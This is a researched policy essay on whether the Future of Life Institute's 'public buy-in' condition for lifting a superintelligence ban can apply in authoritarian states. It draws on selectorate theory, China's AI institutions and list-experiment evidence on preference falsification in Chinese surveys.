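# Public buy-in for superintelligence in authoritarian states

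## What does a public buy-in condition ask of a state without free elections?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

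The second condition, the public buy-in condition, in effect bars anyone from building superintelligence until the public strongly supports it. In a country with free elections and a free press, one can at least imagine how the public would give or refuse its support. In China or Saudi Arabia, where citizens cannot vote the government out and criticising it can be dangerous, it is unclear what would count as strong public support.

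The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wrote and circulated the text, which came out on October 22, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Almost 65,000 people signed it within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and include the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

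The new text followed two earlier ones, neither of which made public support a condition. An open letter from the same institute in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, places the new text between them because it is more prescriptive than a statement of priorities but does not call for a pause on ordinary AI.

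### What the wording leaves open

The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". The closest thing to a definition is in the poll the institute released with it. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It counted people as "bought in" if they thought superhuman AI should go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. On that measure, 16% were bought in, 64% were not, and 16% were ambiguous. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

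That split matters more than the headline figure because the poll measured support for building superintelligence as things stand, while the Statement would lift the ban only after scientists had also agreed that it was safe. Many of the 34% might then support building it. If all of them joined the 16% who already do, support would reach about half, or about two thirds if every ambiguous respondent joined too. The Statement sets no threshold for "strong" buy-in, and in either case 30% would still say never.

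The format of the question also affects poll results. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), its summary of the same poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could back both. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick one of four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted to slow down. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Some opinions may have shifted, and the wording differed, but the format probably explains a good part of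 the gap, which gives whoever writes the question some control over whether the public appears to have bought in.

The condition also leaves open whose public must agree. It could mean the public of the country that builds the system, the public of every country, or the world's population taken together. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complaining at the launch that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and adding that the institute had, although the people it asked were 2,000 Americans. If only the builder's public counts, Americans or Chinese could approve a technology that transforms life in Brazil and Nigeria without anyone there having a say. A forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, warns that the United States or China might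 use superintelligence to limit technological progress in the rest of the world permanently.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to the whole Statement, arguing that nobody would enjoy signing any concrete version of it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child-labour rules are far easier to put into practice. thezvi, who signed the Statement and reports the exchange, doubts that this difference matters in principle.

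That may be right for the first condition. Tegmark's analogy also works reasonably well for the second where voters can replace the legislature that defines the terms. It is much weaker in an authoritarian state, where the government whose decision the condition is supposed to restrain would also decide what "strong" means, choose the question and announce the result.

Under the condition's wording, the ban applies by default and buy-in lifts it, so a public that has expressed no view has not bought in. This means that the scarcity of visible opposition to AI in China does not count as agreement. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes this scarcity to state control of speech and organisation, and warns against reading it as consensus.

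### Three jobs that buy-in could do

There are at least three reasons to want public support for superintelligence even if scientists have already agreed that it is safe, and they require different things of a country's institutions.

One reason to require public buy-in is that it would authorise the decision to build superintelligence. Superintelligence would change the lives of people who never chose to use it, and the Statement's context paragraph lists possible risks ranging from losses of freedom, dignity and control to human extinction. Scientists can estimate those risks, but they have no special standing to accept them for everyone else. Bengio said at the launch that the public needs a much stronger say in such decisions. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the Statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which covers its first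 condition but leaves out public buy-in.

Public involvement can also reveal risks and harms that rulers and developers miss. Wang recounts that in the United States, parents have sued over chatbots that they allege contributed to their children's suicides, labour groups have raised concerns about workplace monitoring, and environmental activists have challenged the energy and water demands of data centres. These people supplied information without being asked to approve anything, and they did so in public, where officials and companies found it harder to ignore.

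The last job is to slow down a hasty project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level), because otherwise an angry public would not let them build it. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that developers treat public anger as an obstacle. Opposition can slow a project even when it is badly informed or purely self-interested. If a town blocks a data centre because of the noise, safety researchers gain the same few months as if its residents had feared extinction.

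A substitute for a free vote may do one job well and fail at another. A government could learn from a confidential survey what frightens people, without the survey slowing anything. A town that blocks a data centre causes delay but doesn't authorise anything on behalf of other towns. A unanimous vote in a legislature that the ruling party controls looks the most like authorisation, but it may not inform the government, slow anything or authorise anything.

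### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose rulers the people cannot remove in free and fair elections. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates political systems with the help of thousands of country experts, divides autocracies into two types. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed autocracy as a state that holds no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy also has equality before the law and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

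China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are closed autocracies on this scale, while Russia and India are electoral autocracies. V-Dem marks the category of some countries as uncertain because they are so close to a boundary, but China and the three Gulf monarchies are not among them.

At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies, home to 74% of the world's population. If the buy-in condition means the world's public, about three quarters of that public live under governments they cannot vote out. If it means each nation's public, it needs some way to apply in those 92 states. The condition avoids this difficulty only if it counts the builder's public alone and the builder is a democracy.

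Few of the 92 matter directly for frontier AI, the most capable systems currently available. China matters as a developer, with the most advanced AI of any authoritarian state. Wang describes the effort as state-led. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and government funding, procurement and regulation have since pushed companies, banks and research institutes towards that goal. The Gulf monarchies matter as hosts and investors because they can offer the money and energy that foreign companies need for the data centres that train and run large models. A Gulf government could therefore help to bring about superintelligence without developing it, so the phrase "the country that builds" is ambiguous.

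### Four tests, tried on the United States

Judging a substitute for a free vote requires a standard that does not assume elections. Four tests of consent cover most of what that standard needs: whether people are informed about what they are agreeing to, whether they can refuse safely, whether someone counts their views honestly, and whether those views can change the decision. Authorising a decision requires all four. Revealing harms depends mostly on people being able to refuse safely and on an official being willing to listen. Slowing a project requires only part of the fourth, because people can delay a decision without being able to reverse it.

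It would be unfair to compare China's results on these tests with those of an imaginary democracy, since the United States has not held a vote on superintelligence either.

Americans know a moderate amount about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. About a quarter got 12 or more right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people. Ignorance does not seem to drive the opposition, since 72% of the high scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the low scorers. Self-ratings make this less clear, because people who were bought in more often claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and more of them worked in tech. Either way, Americans can look up the arguments on both sides, and Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI was controversial before asking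 what they thought.

Saying no to superintelligence is fairly safe in the United States. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who publicly backed a bill to ban superintelligence while still working there. In China, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national online identity system would extend state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, according to Wang. US freedom of expression has declined, however, and Nord and colleagues put it at its lowest level in 60 years.

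The United States does well on honest counting, mainly because no single body does the counting. A sceptic could discount the 2025 poll because the institute that published it was campaigning for a ban, but other organisations have since run their own polls. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the AP-NORC polling centre, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The results differ on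 how far people would go in stopping or slowing AI, but they all show a cautious public.

The United States struggles with the fourth test. Days before the midterm elections of November 2026, large majorities in polls had not produced a federal decision, and Mousicos wrote that no federal AI law had passed. Fortune reported that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight and that the bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to pass Congress. Congress is also poorly placed to force a decision. V-Dem's measure of its power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century.

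Unlike Chinese citizens, Americans can vote out politicians who ignore them. Nord and colleagues judge that US elections remain stable "for now", and politicians do seem to respond to the prospect of losing one. Fortune reports that several possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried out AI proposals in September 2026. California's governor also ordered faster implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. But elections are a slow way to influence AI policy. They come on fixed dates and are decided on many issues at once, and a company could finish building superintelligence between two of them.

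Even the lawmakers most hostile to superintelligence have not tried to write the buy-in condition into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes an outright ban, a new federal agency with a board of expert advisers, prison terms of up to 20 years and a policy of seeking international agreements. It includes no referendum or other test of public support. If Congress passed the bill, the public's only part in the decision would be to have elected the legislators who voted for it and to be able to vote them out afterwards.

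## Whose support does an authoritarian government need to build advanced AI?

Unlike American politicians, Xi Jinping does not owe his job to voters, but he still depends on people who could refuse to carry out his orders or try to replace him. The political scientist Victor Shih says in *Victor Shih on ‘coalitions of the weak’ and how China is ruled* that almost everyone who studies authoritarian regimes agrees that dictators need a coalition of officials to govern. Selectorate theory is a well-known attempt to explain how the size of that coalition affects what a government does.

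### How selectorate theory works

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The core of the model already appears in their 2002 article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. They assume that all leaders want to stay in office, since leaders must hold office to achieve any other political aim.

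The selectorate, S, is everyone with some formal or practical part in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy it is the electorate. In a one-party state it is the people whose Party post or military rank lets them install or remove leaders, and in Saudi Arabia it includes the royal family, according to Harvard Growth Lab's talk on selectorate theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

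A leader can buy support with private rewards that go only to members of the coalition, such as monopolies, bribes and government contracts for friends. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone. The leader keeps whatever is left after paying for both.

Suppose the leader has a budget of 1,000 and can either share it equally among the W members of the coalition or spend it all on a public good worth 5 to each person in the country. Sharing gives each member 1,000/W, so members prefer the cash if W is below 200 and the public good if W is above 200. A coalition of 50 would take the cash, worth 20 each, even in a country of a million people, where the public good would be worth 5 million in total. A coalition of 1,000 would get only 1 each in cash, so it would prefer the public good. Even a leader who cares only about keeping the coalition's support would then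 provide the public good, because it is the cheaper way to buy that support.

Supporters' loyalty depends on the ratio W/S. A rival trying to win over one of the leader's supporters can offer to spend the whole budget on his backers immediately, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them on afterwards, because once in power he will pick the W people he likes best from all S. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors put a defector's chance of staying in the new coalition at W/S. When that chance is low, the leader can keep supporters loyal with smaller rewards.

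In an example with the same budget of 1,000, the leader has a coalition of 10 and gives only private rewards, and supporters value a reward next year at 90% of the same reward today. A rival can offer each of them a one-time reward of 100. If the selectorate has 20 members, a defector has a 50% chance of staying in the rival's coalition afterward, and the model implies that the leader must pay each supporter about 18 a year to match the offer. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, that chance falls to 1%, so the leader can pay each supporter about 10 a year and keep roughly 900.

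Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders with a small coalition and a large selectorate have the largest surplus to spend on their own goals. Such a leader could spend it on a race to superintelligence or on a very thorough safety programme, so under this theory, a lot depends on what one person believes.

### Does the logic apply to AI safety?

AI safety looks like a public good. If a government delays a dangerous system to test it properly, everyone is safer, including people who contributed nothing. The delay mainly hurts those who would have gained from speed, such as companies with contracts and officials hoping for promotion. A small coalition would therefore probably choose speed.

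That reasoning works well for harms that fall on outsiders. A clerk who loses her job to an AI system, or a man wrongly flagged by a surveillance system, suffers a loss that no member of the coalition shares. Members therefore have almost no reason to prevent it, however strong the evidence that it will happen. Surveillance may even help them stay in power.

Extinction would kill the coalition's members too. Suppose each member values survival at 10,000, and spending the budget of 1,000 on safety would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That cut is worth 100 to each member, the same amount each would get if a coalition of 10 shared out the budget instead. If they expected a larger cut, they would choose safety. Members of a coalition of 1,000 would get only 1 each from sharing out the budget, so they would choose safety if they expected it to cut the risk by more than a hundredth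 of a percentage point.

Small coalitions therefore need much more convincing about extinction risk, but evidence can convince them. The theory's prediction of neglect is thus much weaker for extinction than for unemployment. That prediction could be wrong in either direction. The budget of 1,000 probably understates the rewards of superintelligence, and coalition members who expected vast wealth or permanent rule might accept a much higher risk. But an AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and censors would let a leader rule with fewer supporters, which gives members a selfish reason to fear even a perfectly safe AI.

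Much therefore depends on what China's leaders believe about the risk. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He thinks Americans interpret each new development as a step toward AGI, while China's leaders have not concluded that AGI is approaching. There are signs that their view is changing, however. In mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, though, and some readers may take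 the warning as its own view rather than a change of policy.

China's climate policy suggests that a small coalition can come to take a shared danger seriously. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers reached a turning point in the late 2000s and now believe that climate change is serious. Energy security alone would not explain why China is trying so hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement. This is decent evidence against a strict reading of the theory, but clean energy also created a huge export industry that brought plenty of private rewards. AI safety has no comparable industry so far.

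### Which Chinese institutions have a say over AI

Formally, China's selectorate is small. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, uses the term for the roughly 200 full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, whom the Party constitution authorises to elect the top leaders. Above them are the Politburo, with about 25 members, and its seven-member Standing Committee, the most powerful of the three bodies.

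In practice, the Central Committee probably has little say in choosing the top leaders. Its members automatically approve the elections to the Politburo and the Standing Committee, according to the New York Review of Books. ChinaFile's *The Red Emperor* says the top leaders come from the Politburo, the Central Committee and the Party congress, but those bodies do not choose them.

Outsiders do not know who is in the winning coalition, but the best clue may be whom Xi has treated as dangerous. Shirk recounts that in his first term Xi purged six powerful figures over alleged coup attempts, including a former security chief and two senior generals. He also gave the Central Military Commission, which he heads, sole charge of the paramilitary police. All Party members had to watch a documentary that blamed the Soviet collapse on corrupt and confused leaders, not on the public. This suggests that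 Xi worries most about Politburo colleagues, commanders and security chiefs, so they very likely belong to the coalition.

The table below lists the main bodies. The middle column is an inference from Shirk's account and from what each body does. The last column largely follows *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank.

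| Body | Part in keeping the leader in power | What it gains from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | The leader's closest colleagues and likeliest rivals | Settles disputes between speed and control |
| Central Committee | Formally elects the top leaders | Mixed, because ministers, generals and provincial leaders all sit on it |
| Ministry of State Security and Cyberspace Administration | Watch for plots and limit dissent | Gain from control |
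| National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Deliver growth | Gain from speed |
| Military | Could back or block a coup | Gains from speed |
| Provincial and local leaders | Carry out policy and keep order | Gain from speed |
| AI firms | No formal part | Gain from speed, within political limits |

Lee argues that the main tension in China is between control and speed, whereas Americans debate safety against speed. Officials at the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China worry that AI could weaken the Party's hold on information and social order. The ministry is the civilian intelligence service, and the administration oversees online content rules, algorithm filings and the labelling of synthetic media. In a September 2026 essay on AI risks, the state security minister proposed stronger Party leadership,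 not slower development.

The control side wants AI that does not embarrass or threaten the Party. A superintelligence that obeyed the Party would meet that demand, and so would a badly tested one until it stopped obeying, so it would be a mistake to count on the control side to support caution. In terms of selectorate theory, they are protecting the coalition's own security, which is much closer to a private reward than to a public good.

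Officials who favour speed also want something other than superintelligence. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are central to carrying out the government's "AI+" plan. The plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China Brief (2025) notes that the plan also ties frontier models to industrial upgrading, but officials could meet an adoption target with models much like today's. Local officials want to build computing centres and show that businesses are using AI, and neither goal requires much more advanced models. They also have to deal with residents who object to what they build.

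The firms have the most direct interest in more powerful systems. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and that other Chinese labs have talked to investors about self-improving AI. Chorzempa calls this reading an outlier, though the labs' own statements support it. But firms have little power over the leader, and Lee says they usually worry more about breaking content rules, which could ruin their business, than about future capabilities.

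Lee finds little sign in public doctrine that any group in the military favors restraint. The military made "intelligentization", the use of AI in warfare, a formal objective in 2019. A smaller community, in which Shanghai AI Laboratory is prominent, works on frontier risks, but it seems to have much less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

The two sides also overlap. MIIT helped to issue the content-labelling rules, and a think tank under it is central to safety evaluations and national AI standards, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration keeps its influence over AI safety through yearly updates to a framework from the technical standards body TC260. *AI Under Heaven—01* describes how the planning commission, MIIT and the Cyberspace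 Administration each published a document in July 2026 claiming a role in international AI governance. Ministries that compete for safety work as well as for growth could probably accept a slowdown if it came with new powers and budgets.

But none of them could impose one on the others. An interviewee quoted by China Media Project after a major Party meeting in 2024 said that China's leaders had once seen AI mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the Cyberspace Administration, but now saw it as a question of national power. A decision to stop short of superintelligence would almost certainly have to come from the top leadership.

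### How far to trust the theory

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weak. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so a test has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy, such as a free press. To try to do this, the 2003 book controlled for only the part of its democracy measure that didn't overlap with coalition size. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes the whole overlap to coalition size, exactly as if the book had not controlled for democracy at all.

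When they reran the tests with the ordinary measure of democracy, 33 of 70 results failed. In 28 cases the effect was no longer statistically significant, and in five it was significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending. The book's estimate of how much a large coalition adds to life expectancy was more than four times too big.

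The theory's proponents admitted the error and published new tests that they said supported the theory. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, report the exchange and remain sceptical, mainly because the measures of W and S are so crude. Clarke and Stone themselves accept that the theory may be right and the data at fault. The arithmetic of the worked example holds either way, but it is doubtful whether coalition size explains much about real governments. The United States adds to that doubt, because its winning coalition is enormous and Congress has still not passed the stronger AI safety rules that large majorities there want.

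China is a hard case for the theory too. Gallagher and Hanson point out that, according to the theory, every communist state should look like North Korea, with a privileged elite and little improvement in anyone else's life. China and Vietnam have instead combined repression with rapid growth and large falls in poverty. Their explanation is that a coalition's composition matters at least as much as its size, whereas the model treats all members as interchangeable. This is the most useful correction for AI, because ten heads of industrial ministries would probably choose different AI policies from ten security chiefs, although W is 10 in both cases.

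The original model also gives outsiders almost no power. They can work less if taxes rise too far, but they cannot rebel. A later version added revolution, but it treated schools, roads and free speech as a single public good, so a ruler in the model could not provide growth while tightening censorship, which is roughly what China has done. *Accountability in One-Party Government* (Gilli and Li, 2014) models China's reforms with leaders who fear both removal by the selectorate and revolt by citizens, and both threats shape policy. If that model is right, public anger about AI could matter even though the public has no part in choosing the leader.

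The winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) are especially hard to measure in autocracies. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2015) argues that both terms are of doubtful use where formal rules for changing leaders do not exist or do not matter, and calls the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. In China, if S is the 200 full members of the Central Committee and W is the seven members of the Standing Committee, W/S is 3.5% and the theory predicts very loyal supporters. If W is instead a majority of the Central Committee, W/S is just over half and the theory predicts that Xi is in constant danger.

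Susan Shirk's rival account, "reciprocal accountability", avoids some of this because it starts from how the Party works. Shirk developed it in a 1993 book on China's economic reforms. Top leaders appoint the officials who fill the Central Committee, and the Central Committee formally elects the top leaders, so each side has some power over the other's careers. A top leader therefore has reason to offer policies that suit ministers and provincial leaders, who in turn have reason not to push the top leader too far. *A Model of Chinese Central Government* formalizes the idea and finds that a selectorate of intermediate size restrains a self-serving leader most.

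If this applies to AI, ministries and provinces would have real bargaining power over a superintelligence project. But the theory may describe the China of the 1990s and 2000s better than today's. In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee held advisory straw polls on who should lead. In 2017 Xi replaced them with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself. Officials have less bargaining power without even an informal vote on the leader, and Shirk concluded that Xi was returning China to personal rule.

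### Assent needed and assent owed

If any of these accounts is roughly right, China could build superintelligence with the support of Xi, the colleagues and commanders strong enough to remove him, and the officials who could wreck the project by obstructing it. Some of them have something close to a de facto veto, meaning they can stop a decision in practice without any legal right to do so. The rest of the population matters if its anger threatens the people at the top.

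Selectorate theory identifies the people who can punish a leader, but they need not be the people who bear the risk, so the theory doesn't show whose agreement the leader ought to seek. A factory owner who wants to dump waste in a river needs a loan from the bank and workers who will turn up. He doesn't need the agreement of the villagers downstream, even though they have the strongest claim to be asked. In the same way, a general who could stage a coup has no better standing than a scientist to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of a farmer in Anhui.

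The coalition's support could still serve one purpose of public buy-in, because commanders or ministers might slow superintelligence down if enough of them feared it. But they would first have to voice that fear, which is dangerous for them too. Shirk describes how Xi revived the practice of making senior officials, including the Politburo, criticise themselves and pledge loyalty, and how Party members must avoid "improper discussion" that questions central policies. A unanimous Politburo vote for superintelligence might therefore not show that its members were in favour.

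## What do people in China say about AI, and can surveys there be trusted?

Ordinary people in China also have reasons to keep some opinions to themselves. This matters because surveys are the most obvious substitute for a vote, and those done in China appear to show very favourable attitudes to AI.

### What the surveys found

In September 2026 Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Its article, *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), credits the figure only to "a recent survey". Wang had given the same figure in June, compared with 35% for the United States, and attributed it to a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. If Xinhua used the same study, its data were more than a year and a half old, because the fieldwork ended in January 2025.

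The 69% figure for people in China who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks may have been copied from a different question. The China summary of University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 69% as the share who think current safeguards are sufficient. Its only figure on risks and benefits is the 10% who think the risks are greater. Both results could be 69%, which would leave about a fifth of respondents neutral on risks and benefits.

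In the study's other results for China, 92% of respondents accepted or approved of AI, 68% were willing to trust it, and 89% expected a range of benefits. But 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, 51% had experienced or observed some, and 63% thought AI needed regulation.

Other surveys show a similar contrast with the United States. According to Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. The polling firm Ipsos put the Chinese figure at 78% in 2022, the highest of any country it polled.

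*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the Melbourne study, compares 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. Average worry about AI rose in every country except China, where it fell slightly. But willingness to rely on AI also fell in China, from 5.3 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, so people there did not simply become more enthusiastic about AI.

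### Who answered, and about what

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed a little over 1,000 people in each country online, through a commercial panel. In China, 76% of the sample had a university degree, a far higher share than in the population. Only 10% were over 65, compared with 17% in a representative sample, and respondents were more urban than the population. Across the study, younger and university-educated people trusted AI more, so the Chinese percentages are probably somewhat too high.

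The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, so the gap between China and the United States is unlikely to be just a product of the sample. But these controls can't do much to account for people who never join online panels, because a retired farmer who fills in internet surveys is probably not typical of retired farmers.

The questions are a bigger problem for using the results as evidence of buy-in. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote people, or AI in general. They then asked about trust, acceptance and risk in relation to that subject. About three quarters of the sample therefore judged a particular existing application, and nobody judged superintelligence.

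There appears to be no published survey of the general Chinese public about superintelligence, a ban on it, or loss of control over AI. Pollsters in China could run one. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, has its own public opinion laboratory. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses the academy's 2019 and 2023 surveys of urban residents to study how many people know about and use AI, but it does not cover what kind of AI they think anyone should build.

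Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024 for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Yet 60.7% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Existential risk ranked third among their concerns, behind surveillance and misinformation. Students at China's two most prestigious universities don't represent the whole population, but their answers show that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still have doubts about how countries are developing it.

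### How a survey can detect fear

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating an opinion one doesn't hold because it is risky to state one's real opinion. He used it to explain why the Soviet regime, which had seemed solid, collapsed so quickly. People who disliked the regime heard everyone around them praise it, concluded that they were nearly alone, and praised it too. Once a few people had spoken out safely, others realized that their own views were shared. Direct survey questions can give the same false picture of public opinion if respondents suspect that the authorities will see their answers.

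A list experiment tries to get round this by never asking anyone for the dangerous answer. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people support a leader, and randomly divides 2,000 respondents into two equal groups. The control group reads three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". The treatment group reads the same three plus "I support the leader". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

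If the control group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.7, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70% of people support the leader. If 94% say they do when asked directly, the gap of 24 percentage points is an estimate of preference falsification.

A person who answers "two" could mean any two of the four statements, so the answer doesn't reveal whether they support the leader. But an answer of zero reveals that they don't. Careful researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that almost everyone will agree with at least one.

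The method is imprecise. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, compared with about 1 point for the direct question. Careless answers can also be mistaken for fear of answering honestly. If a fifth of respondents typed "two" without reading either list, true support of 94% would appear as about 75%.

### How much do people in China conceal?

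Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) reports four list experiments from an online survey in China, using standard questions about support for the regime. People overstated their support by 16 to 22 percentage points when asked directly. The version published in 2019 put the gap at about 25 points, according to Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List*.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two larger online surveys, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents selected to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list experiments put his support at 65 to 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86% when people were asked directly and just over 50% in the list experiment. Only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason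 when asked directly, but the list experiment indicated that fear of repression kept nearly 40% of respondents from protesting.

The researchers consider their estimates of support to be upper limits, because some respondents may have feared online surveillance even with a list. They base this partly on the fact that support fell further on the questions that mentioned the leadership less directly. They may be right, but a person can also admire Xi and sincerely doubt that the system is the best one. Excluding inattentive respondents gave much the same results, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

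Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, collects these and three other Chinese list experiments. The gaps vary a great deal:

| Study | Mode | Subject of the question | Gap between direct and list answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang (2016) | Face to face | Trust in the national government | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Online | Trust in national leaders | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) | Online | Confidence in the national government | About 25 points |
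| Nicholson and Huang (2022) | Online | Trust in central and local government | 5 to 14 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) | Online | Support for Xi, the government and the system | More than 25 points on average |

Tang's study is the only one of the five with a nationally representative sample, but its harmless statements included facts others could check, such as attending a sports match every week. Interviewers in China have also reported seeing respondents count the items on their fingers. Both make answers less anonymous, so the study's estimate of 4 points is probably too low.

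There is also evidence that people in China mostly answer surveys honestly. Harvard's Ash Center ran a series of face-to-face surveys between 2003 and 2016, and in the last one more than nine in ten respondents said they were satisfied with the central government. Satisfaction with local government was noticeably lower, and people who were afraid to criticise anyone in power would presumably have praised both. The gap is limited evidence of honesty, though, because complaining about a township official is much safer than complaining about Beijing.

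*In Search of Self-Censorship* looks at how often people skip questions about the regime or answer "don't know", on the assumption that a frightened person can do this instead of lying. In many authoritarian states people do so no more often than people in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that citizens of autocracies widely feign support. But the rates are higher in states with no electoral competition for the executive, and China is one of those states.

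In Russia, Frye and colleagues found about 80% support for Vladimir Putin with a list experiment and 87% with a direct question, a gap of 7 points. People under an authoritarian government therefore don't necessarily hide their views in large numbers. The result also makes the larger Chinese gaps more credible, because it shows that list experiments don't produce 25-point gaps everywhere.

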